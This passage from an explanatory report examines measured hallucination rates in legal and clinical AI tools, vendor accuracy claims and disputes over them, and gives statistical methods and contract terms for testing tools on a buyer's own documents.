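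Measurements partly support this argument. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both tools made the students much more productive. The trial measured finished work, so the Vincent AI result may partly be due to students checking its output.

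### Where retrieval still fails

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools in spring 2024. They found examples of errors at each stage, from the search to the written answer.

The search may find the wrong passage because most retrieval software looks for text that resembles the question. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Knowing what to search for can also take legal reasoning. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI fetched material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

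A model may misstate a source even when it has the right passage. One court opinion described an announcement by the company that ran the online world Second Life, the defendant in the case, that it would recognise users' rights in their digital creations. When researchers tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, it presented this as the court's own position. It also wrongly attributed a rule to the Supreme Court, which had decided the opposite.

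A model can also cite a real source for something the source doesn't support. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case as good law and cited the decision that overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that testers should judge whether an authority supports a claim in the relevant place, court and period, not just whether it exists. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up, but checking whether a real one supports the claim takes much longer.

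Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made checking even harder. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software hid citations to overruled cases but left in the statements that came from them. If so, users had no source for some of the claims most likely to be false.

Finally, the model may supply an answer even when the documents do not contain one. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It found a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, and presented it as one of his opinions.

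Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured how often models choose an answer when none of the listed answers is right. The test used CaseHOLD, in which a model reads part of a court opinion and picks which of five holdings (court decisions on a point of law) belongs to a case the opinion cites. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case. Six general-purpose language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Most of the models were small and cheap, and Demir kept their reasoning to a minimum, so the strongest models may do better.

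Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the questions that had no right answer. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that had a right answer, while the language models did so in fewer than 8%. A model using retrieval must therefore still choose between guessing and abstaining, as it does when it answers from memory.

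### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before testing the tools, so they couldn't choose questions the tools had already failed.

- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
- 70 depended on the place or time, such as questions about overturned cases or about points on which US appeals courts disagree.
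- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise.

The researchers put these questions to Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and to two products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without any documents.

People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. They counted it as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations. Another grader independently labelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

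| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and 6 or 7 for Westlaw's. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

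Without access to documents, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the three tools. But the researchers had instructed it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably discouraged it from abstaining. Some of the difference may come from that instruction rather than from retrieval.

The tools also failed for different reasons. The next table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. A hallucination can have more than one cause.

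| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often found relevant material and then misread it, which better search would not fix. The study found little tendency for the tools to agree with a user's mistaken premise, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected false premises. LLRX nevertheless cites the study among its evidence when warning lawyers that AI tools tend to agree with such premises.

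### "Hallucination-free" citations and the dispute over the test

Magesh and colleagues compared these results with the companies' marketing. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, had claimed that its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

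LexisNexis promises only that each link leads to a real document, not that the document supports the answer. Software can check whether a document exists, so a company could plausibly eliminate broken or invented links. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet this standard.

Both companies objected to the study. Its first version left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's practical guides and articles. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson replied that research into cases and statutes was "not its intended use" for Ask Practical Law AI and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. The company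 then granted access. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded in a Thomson Reuters post that the study included types of questions customers rarely or never asked. In the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions, accuracy was about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The home page also carried a warning that the product could produce inaccuracies.

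Both sets of figures could be correct, because they come from different questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote a difficult test and didn't claim to measure the error rate on lawyers' everyday questions. Their results show that the tools had not eliminated hallucination, but not how often a practising lawyer would have received a wrong answer. Thomson Reuters' figure is more relevant to that question, but it comes from the company's own unpublished tests. Even if it is right, one answer in ten may be inaccurate, which is well above "nearly zero".

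LexisNexis welcomed the comparison with its competitor. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company conceded that no generative AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy and described its promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

### Newer tests of legal tools

The products in the Stanford study have since changed. LexisNexis released a second version of its assistant in 2024 and a product called Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel for Westlaw in August 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises reading the study with caution. It also describes a sign that the problem persists. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel,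 although the authorities cited were all real. The court held that the lawyer should have verified the output.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a test of legal research in October 2025. It used 200 questions on US law, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports accuracy of 79% to 81% for three legal tools, 80% for ChatGPT and 71% for lawyers working without AI. The similar scores for ChatGPT and the legal tools suggest that a specialist legal database gave little advantage on these questions. They don't show that a model can do without retrieval, because ChatGPT could search the web.

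LLRX infers from the accuracy scores that about one answer in five contained an error. The error rate may have been lower, because the legal tools sometimes gave no answer. The test also left out the market leaders. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results published. If sellers can withhold bad results, the published scores will be better than those of the market as a whole.

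In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), Stanford researchers tested Westlaw and LexisNexis again, using the tools each company sells for surveying the law of all 50 US states. They asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states have particular unemployment insurance laws.

| | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of existing laws found |
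|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool from Stanford | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw AI found most of the laws but also reported nearly 600 that weren't on the official list. Lexis+ AI made fewer of these errors but missed 71% of the laws on the list. A lawyer who saw no entry for a state would probably conclude that it had no such law. The numbers of false positives for Westlaw AI and STARA imply that the right answer was "yes" for about 40% of the questions. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 60%, roughly the same as either commercial tool.

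These scores may be too low. The answers used for scoring came from a survey by US Department of Labor lawyers, which had gaps. For example, STARA found self-employment assistance laws that the lawyers had missed in five states. After Afane and colleagues corrected such gaps, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. But they concentrated on STARA's apparent errors, and some of them had helped build it, so the 92% isn't comparable with the commercial tools' uncorrected scores. Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut the background to each question.

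STARA's results suggest that developers can improve retrieval by keeping track of where each provision sits in the legal code and adding the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it. Ordinary retrieval with a language model reached only 66% on the same questions.

Independent tests of legal tools remain rare and soon go out of date. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each study as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks. A buyer will seldom find a current, published error rate for a specific product on a specific kind of work.

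### A claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000

Advertising a very low error rate is a more modest promise than advertising no hallucinations, but it can be almost as hard to support. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure.

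At least four Texas hospitals used the software. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It paid no penalty but agreed to conditions on its future advertising. Fox explains in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that, for five years, Pieces must either define any accuracy measure it advertises and describe how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor check the claim.

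The investigation relied on the Texas consumer protection statute, not a law about AI. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) notes that the statute, like those of many other states, prohibits false or misleading practices in any trade. The company denied the allegations and the settlement sets no legal precedent, but sellers in other industries and states could face similar complaints.

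A company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support Pieces' figure with 95% confidence, because n error-free cases support a rate below about 3/n. One severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000. If a reviewer took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. If reviewers missed a fifth of the severe errors, the company would need 375,000 summaries in which they found none.

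Counting only severe errors makes a low rate more plausible, but it doesn't reduce the number of summaries needed to demonstrate it.

The error rate also depends on whether the unit is a statement or a summary. If each summary contained 20 statements and no summary had more than one error, one false statement in 100,000 would mean one faulty summary in 5,000.

### What unchecked output has cost

People who pass on a hallucination often face the consequences. Hicks (2026) recalls in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Researcher Damien Charlotin's public database now lists more than 2,000 court decisions involving material fabricated by AI, most of them about people who represented themselves.

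Demir counted 2,203 matters in such a database, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. Checking only whether a cited case exists would therefore miss many of the errors that reach courts. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI.

Consulting firms have made similar mistakes. In 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report after readers found invented references in it. Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026) that a KPMG publication about AI was full of hallucinations.

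### Wording that a seller can defend

A defensible claim gives a rate, what counts as an error, the inputs the rate applies to, how errors were judged and the date of the test. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, prefers "errors" or "inaccuracies" to "hallucinations", because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. That is sensible advice for advertising, since customers also care whether the tool misreads real cases.

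For example, a company that sells a legal research tool could write:

> In October 2026, we tested version 4.1 on 1,000 questions, drawn at random from those our US customers asked in September. It answered 900 and declined 100. Two independent lawyers checked every answer against the cited sources, and a third settled disagreements. They found a false statement or an unsupported citation in 45 of the 900 answers, or 5%.

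The figures in this statement are invented, but from one like it a buyer could learn, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among answers to similar questions was below 6.5%. The buyer could also see that the tool declined a tenth of the questions, and judge whether their own questions resemble those in the test. A firm that works mainly on Canadian law, for example, would know that the error rate may not apply to it.

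Thomson Reuters' claim of about 90% accuracy included a description of the questions and the grading, but lacked a date, the exact number of questions and the share that the tool declined to answer. LexisNexis could defend a promise that every link opens a real document if it added that the document may not support the answer.

The date and version number let the buyer identify which product the figure applies to. If the company changes the model or the search software in November, it can still publish the October result as the rate for version 4.1, but not for the new version.

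## Testing a tool before purchase on documents it has not seen

A buyer who can't find a published error rate for a product can measure one. The best evidence comes from held-out documents, which neither the model nor the vendor has seen. A buyer who runs this test before signing a contract can still choose another product if this one performs poorly on their own kind of work.

### Why demonstrations and public benchmarks are weak evidence

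In a demonstration, the vendor chooses the documents and can rehearse the questions. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, an article by the AI evaluation research group TAIRC, points out that a demonstration can show that a product works under selected conditions but not how often it fails under others. A buyer whose files include crooked scans and 400-page contracts learns little from watching the tool summarise a clean ten-page contract.

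Public benchmarks have a different weakness, since models may have been trained on the questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, which OpenAI published in 2024. It doesn't measure hallucination, but it shows how a public test can become unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. All three models it checked, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID number to do so.

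The benchmark's answer key was also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, although three experts had checked each one before publication.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

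Contamination doesn't always change a ranking. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has public and private questions. The rankings of 47 model configurations on the two sets were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.97. A buyer could reasonably use a ranking like this to make a shortlist, but it wouldn't give the error rate on their own files.

Keeping the questions private solves only part of the problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways a model can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. The table applies them to a buyer's test.

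| Source of the unfair advantage | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The question was in the training data | A question from a public benchmark | Write new questions and keep them private |
| The source document was in the training data | A new question about a published court decision | Use unpublished documents |
| The training data revealed a later outcome | A request to predict the result of a case that has since ended | Use events from after the model's training |
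| The pattern is familiar | A standard lease with the usual notice period | Change names and numbers, then compare the scores |
| The tool finds the answer during the test | An answer key in a folder that the tool can search | Store the answers elsewhere and review the tool's activity logs |

A familiar pattern does no harm if nearly all of the buyer's leases are standard, because the tool will have the same advantage in actual use. It becomes a problem when a lease has an unusual notice period and the tool gives the usual one.

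### Building the test

The buyer's own staff can build a test in six steps.

1. List recent files from the work that the tool will do, such as all the claims an insurer closed last quarter. Pick files from the list with random numbers, so that nobody can favour easy ones.
2. Draw extra files from the difficult kinds, including poor scans, very long files, spreadsheets and unusual formats.
3. Have one expert write a question about each file, with the answer and the passage that supports it. A second expert answers the question without seeing the first answer. If they disagree, they correct or drop the question before any tool runs.
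4. Write down the scoring rules and the pass mark.
5. Give the vendor separate practice files for setting up the product. Keep the test files, questions and answers from the vendor until the test begins.
6. Put every question through the complete product, from an ordinary staff account, and record the version, the settings and the date.

Experts should write the answers before they see the tool's replies, because a fluent reply can persuade a reader that it is right. They will still make some mistakes, as the audits of the programming tests show. After the test, they should recheck a random sample of the answers they marked correct as well as those they marked wrong. If they recheck only the wrong ones, corrections can only raise the tool's score.

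The extra difficult files need separate treatment in the results. Suppose poor scans are 5% of a buyer's files. A random draw of 200 files would contain about ten, which is too few to measure, so the buyer tests 150 ordinary files and 50 poor scans. The tool makes 2 errors on the ordinary files (1.3%) and 10 on the scans (20%). The raw error rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%, but the estimate for the normal mix of work is

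0.95 × 1.3% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.3%.

The separate figure of 20% is also useful, because the buyer could send poor scans to a person instead.

Step 6 specifies the complete product because errors can also come from the software around the model, which turns scans into text, divides long files, searches them and filters the replies. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI upgraded this kind of surrounding software and the limits on how much text the models could process. A model's score therefore may not apply to a product that contains it. TAIRC adds that a reseller or contractor may have put its own filters or search software between the model and the user.

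Testing a cloud product sends the files and questions to someone else's servers. The buyer should first get a written agreement that the vendor won't inspect, keep or train on them. The answer key can stay on the buyer's own systems. It also helps to write more questions than the first test needs and save the rest for later tests.

### How much 200 questions can establish

Suppose a tool gives 6 wrong answers to 200 questions, an error rate of 3%. The true rate on similar questions could be higher or lower, and a 95% interval gives a plausible range. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formula tends to make this range too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

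(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 200, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. The usual formula gives 0.6% to 5.4%. For a tool that made no errors, it would give a margin of zero, whereas the 3/n rule puts the upper limit at about 1.5%.

A rival tool makes 10 errors on the same questions, an error rate of 5% with an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle which tool is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions are often hard for both.

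Only the questions that one tool got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If both tools missed the same four questions, the first tool missed two others and the rival missed six others. Two equally good tools would split those eight questions at least this unevenly 29% of the time, which is the chance of getting at least six heads or at least six tails in eight coin tosses. The evidence against the rival would be strongest if it had missed all six questions the first tool missed, plus four more. Equally good tools would still produce a four-to-nothing split 12.5% of the time. So this test can't show that the rival is worse, however the errors overlap.

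Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²,

where d is the difference between the error rates. If each tool answers each question once, v is the share of questions that exactly one tool gets wrong, minus d². The next table shows the result for tools with true error rates of 3% and 5%.

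| Share of questions both tools get wrong | Share only one gets wrong | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (unrelated errors) | 7.7% | about 1,500 |
| 2% | 4% | about 780 |
| 3% (the rival repeats all the better tool's errors) | 2% | about 385 |

If two experts each spend half an hour on every question, 200 questions take 200 hours of expert time and 1,500 take 1,500 hours. A buyer might reasonably treat the tools as equal and choose by price or by the kinds of error they make. Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect. About 190 would distinguish a 3% error rate from a 10% one, even if the two tools' errors were unrelated. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can do these calculations.

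These figures assume one question per document. If a tester writes ten questions about each file to save time, one unreadable scan could cause ten errors. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the one that treated all the questions as independent. In the extreme case, where a tool gets either all or none of a file's questions right, 200 questions about 20 files provide only as much information as one question about each file.

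### Scoring errors, abstentions and citations

The number of wrong answers is only part of the result. The invented figures below fill in the rest for the same two tools.

| | First tool | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 164 | 186 |
| of these, with a citation that doesn't support the answer | 12 | 5 |
| Wrong | 6 | 10 |
| of these, serious | 3 | 1 |
| Abstained | 30 | 4 |

The first tool makes fewer errors partly because it answers fewer questions, 85% compared with the rival's 98%. Among the questions each tool answers, the first has an error rate of 3.5% and the rival 5.1%. Counting citations separately matters because staff will use them to check the tool's work. For tools that summarise documents, TAIRC also suggests counting separately how often they omit provisions and how often they fail to distinguish current rules from superseded ones, since a single accuracy score would hide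 these errors.

To weight the errors by harm, the buyer can estimate how much staff time each outcome takes up. Suppose a serious error, such as a missed deadline for ending a contract, takes up 40 hours, a minor error one hour, a bad citation 15 minutes and an abstention 10 minutes. The first tool's results would then take up about 131 hours and the rival's about 51, so the rival does less harm despite making more errors. But most of that gap comes from three serious errors against one, which could easily be chance. A buyer who expects serious errors to account for most of the lost time needs a larger test on the questions where they can occur. The buyer should include the weights in the scoring rules before the test, because otherwise someone could adjust them to favour one tool.

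### What official guidance requires

Few official guides ask for a test like this one. The closest is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), a rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It requires US federal agencies to test the products they are offered "to the greatest extent practicable", and to use data they have defined themselves when they run independent evaluations. The vendor should have no access to this data, which should resemble the data in real use as closely as possible.

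The conditions about data appear under contract terms for continuing evaluation, not under the rule on testing before an award, so an agency could arguably satisfy that rule by testing a product on data that doesn't meet them. The agency may also let the vendor run the continuing evaluations if the agency monitors them closely and gets detailed results. OMB sets no sample size or maximum error rate. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems or common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as word processors.

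A second OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), specifically concerns language models. It requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Agencies must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, a description of the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs, and they may also request benchmark scores. M-26-04 does not require testing on the agency's own data, though M-25-22 still applies. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, criticised OMB for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

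In the UK, whether a public body can test a tool before purchase depends on how it buys. Under the competitive flexible procedure, shortlisted suppliers build prototypes over two to six weeks, and the buyer gives them access to relevant data or systems for testing. The buyer can test the prototypes on its own data, but the test uses unseen documents only if the buyer has kept some back from the suppliers. In a standard procurement, the buyer compares written proposals without seeing a working demonstration. Buying from a framework, a list of pre-approved suppliers, doesn't include a prototype stage either.

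Buying for Victoria, the Australian state's procurement service, advises agencies to request technical information and evidence of how the supplier governs its AI. It expects agencies to manage hallucination and changes in the model's performance during the contract. Its guidance does not specify a test on the buyer's documents before purchase, but it tells agencies to complete a separate AI assurance framework at the planning stage.

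*Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, a guide chapter from the public procurement non-profit Open Contracting Partnership, advises buyers to discuss false positives and false negatives with technical experts. It recommends trial environments only for innovation procurement. Another chapter, *Key questions to ask*, suggests that buyers consider how to test tools safely before the formal process begins and what level of performance would be "good enough". Neither chapter tells buyers to test tools on their own files.

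According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the US standards agency NIST has drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. NIST (2026) has also started a programme that tests models on hidden data, which reduces contamination, but the data still won't be the buyer's own. For small agencies, TAIRC suggests sharing evaluation work with others, limiting what the tool may do, or requiring the vendor to support the test.

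### Retesting after an update

A new model can invalidate an earlier test even if the product's name stays the same. TAIRC lists other changes that may do so, including new instructions to the model, a different safety filter and a new source of documents. M-25-22 therefore tells agencies to secure the right to evaluate a product regularly, such as every quarter. It also tells them to consider requiring notice of new features.

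The best way to tell whether an update has made a tool worse is to put the same questions to the old and new versions. The buyer should first run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind in its method for detecting changes in models' behaviour, and sets limits in advance on how much change is acceptable. If two runs of the old version disagree on 5 of 200 questions, for instance, and the old and new versions disagree on 6, the update has probably changed little. The buyer can make this comparison only if the vendor keeps the old version available for a while.

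Reusing questions can understate the error rate, because the vendor may have seen them during the first test and corrected those particular answers. A buyer can use old questions to compare results with the first test and new ones to estimate the current error rate. With 200 new questions, a retest would usually detect a rise from 3% to 10% but would often miss a rise to 5%.

### Contract terms

A promise of "no hallucinations" is hard to enforce unless the contract defines "hallucination" and specifies what happens if the product produces one. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor restore the previous version if the new one fails. M-26-04 also directs agencies to identify its requirements as material to payment, which helps them end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a fault. Buying for Victoria recommends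 terms that stop suppliers from adding new AI without approval and let the buyer switch it off.

A clause that states a rate and a remedy could read:

> Twice a year, and after any change of model, the customer will test the product on 200 new questions, each about a different file drawn at random from the customer's recent work. The product must answer at least 170 questions and give no more than 9 wrong answers. Two independent reviewers will grade the answers, and a third will settle disagreements. If the product fails, the supplier has 30 days to correct it or restore the last version that passed. If the product then fails a test on new questions, the customer may withhold the fees for that period and end the contract without penalty.

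The minimum of 170 answers prevents the supplier from passing by making the product decline most questions. With a limit of 9 wrong answers, a pass gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 8%. Showing a lower rate requires a stricter limit or more questions.

| Questions | Rate the test supports | Most wrong answers allowed | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 3% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
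| 200 | below 8% | 9 | 92% |
| 200 | below 5% | 4 | 28% |
| 1,000 | below 5% | 38 | 94% |

A supplier with a good product would have reason to refuse the terms in the second row, because the product would usually fail under them. The supplier might instead propose that the customer prove the error rate is above 5%, which would take at least 16 wrong answers in 200. A result of 5 to 15 wrong answers would then be inconclusive, and the contract would have to state whether the product passes in that case.

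## Testing a tool before purchase on conflicting and missing information

As with poor scans, cases where documents disagree or lack the answer may be too rare in a random sample of files to show how a tool handles them. The buyer therefore needs a second test made up of these cases.

### Four cases and a good reply to each

| Case | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Two documents disagree, and nothing shows which one applies | Two undated versions of a contract set notice periods of 30 and 60 days | Report both periods and cite both versions |
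| A document disagrees with what the model learned in training | A contract defines a month as 28 days | Follow the document |
| A newer version replaces an older one | A 2025 contract replaces one from 2023 | Use the version in force |
| The answer is missing, or the question rests on a false premise | Someone asks how high the late-payment fee is, but the contract doesn't mention one | Abstain, or correct the premise |

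A tool should follow the document when the document settles the question, as a contract does for its own terms. But a document about the world, such as a guide to drug doses, can be wrong. When it is, a good reply gives the document's figure and points out that it looks mistaken.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes two further situations that come up in web searches. Some questions, such as which airport is the largest, have several compatible answers depending on whether size means area or passenger numbers, and a good reply combines them. Other questions, such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes, are disputed, and a good reply summarises both sides neutrally.

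### Two documents that disagree

Strong models could already detect conflicts between documents in 2024 when told to look for them. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on about 1,500 questions with documents that supported different answers, and told them to reply "conflict" when the documents disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-4 models did so about 89% of the time on average, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models about 6%.

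Models do much worse in conditions closer to office work. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on real queries from company logs in China, with added detailed instructions about format, style and the use of sources. The supplied documents contradicted each other in 309 cases, and the models recognised between 18.5% (GPT-4.1) and 44.3% (DeepSeek-R1) of these conflicts. All 13 did better when the instructions covered how to handle conflicts, but the researchers didn't assign those instructions at random, so some of the gain may come from easier questions. Hintsanen found a larger effect in a test of only ten conflicts. GPT-4o-mini silently chose one side in all ten when it had no instruction to abstain, and in none when it had one.

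Stronger models are usually better at recognising conflicts, but many still choose one side without mentioning the other. Among the Qwen3 reasoning models in *EnterpriseRAG*, the share of conflicts recognised rose from 24% at 8 billion parameters to 41% at 235 billion. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models in the study, recognised only 27%.

A tool that recognises a conflict may still handle it badly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on contradictory records of a user's preferences. The models were better at noticing and describing the conflict than at asking the question that would settle it or lowering their confidence. A tool that mentions both notice periods and then confidently recommends one would have the same fault.

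When documents conflict, their order can determine which one a model agrees with. *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models using some of its about 7.5 million pairs of claims and supporting texts. Each model received one text that agreed with what it had learned and one that contradicted it. Larger models tended to favour the later text. When the contradicting text came last, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept its original answer in 56% of the replies that matched either text, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 39%.

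A newer study, *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite preference in six open models. It used multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly without documents. Given one correct and one false document, the models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false document came first and 3.9% when it came second. A buyer can't assume which position will have more influence on a tool's answers, so the test has to include both orders.

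Ordinary accuracy scores can miss a model's failure to handle conflicting sources. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 queries with real search results and had experts label the conflicts. When a query had a right answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning, included it in 91% of its replies. But it handled only 36% of the disputed questions properly, because it often gave one view or leaned heavily towards it. Having the model identify the type of conflict first raised this to 73%, but lowered its score on queries without a conflict from 78% to 75%.

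### A document that contradicts the model's training

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models follow a document over their own answer only when the document is correct. They took 1,294 questions, each with a document that contained the correct answer, and made copies of the documents in which the answer was wrong by varying amounts. The table shows how often two of their six models followed the document.

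| | Document right, model's own answer wrong | Document wrong, model's own answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |

Both columns are necessary because a tool could score perfectly on the first by copying every document, or on the second by ignoring every document.

Models rejected large errors more often than small ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. Small errors therefore make a test harder and probably more realistic.

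*FaithEval* scores the same behaviour the opposite way, counting an answer as correct if it follows the document, even when the document is absurd. On school science questions, GPT-4o was right 96.3% of the time without a document. When a document supported a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time, which is a poor result in *FaithEval* but would be a fairly good one in *ClashEval*. A buyer has to decide which behaviour they want before scoring any tool.

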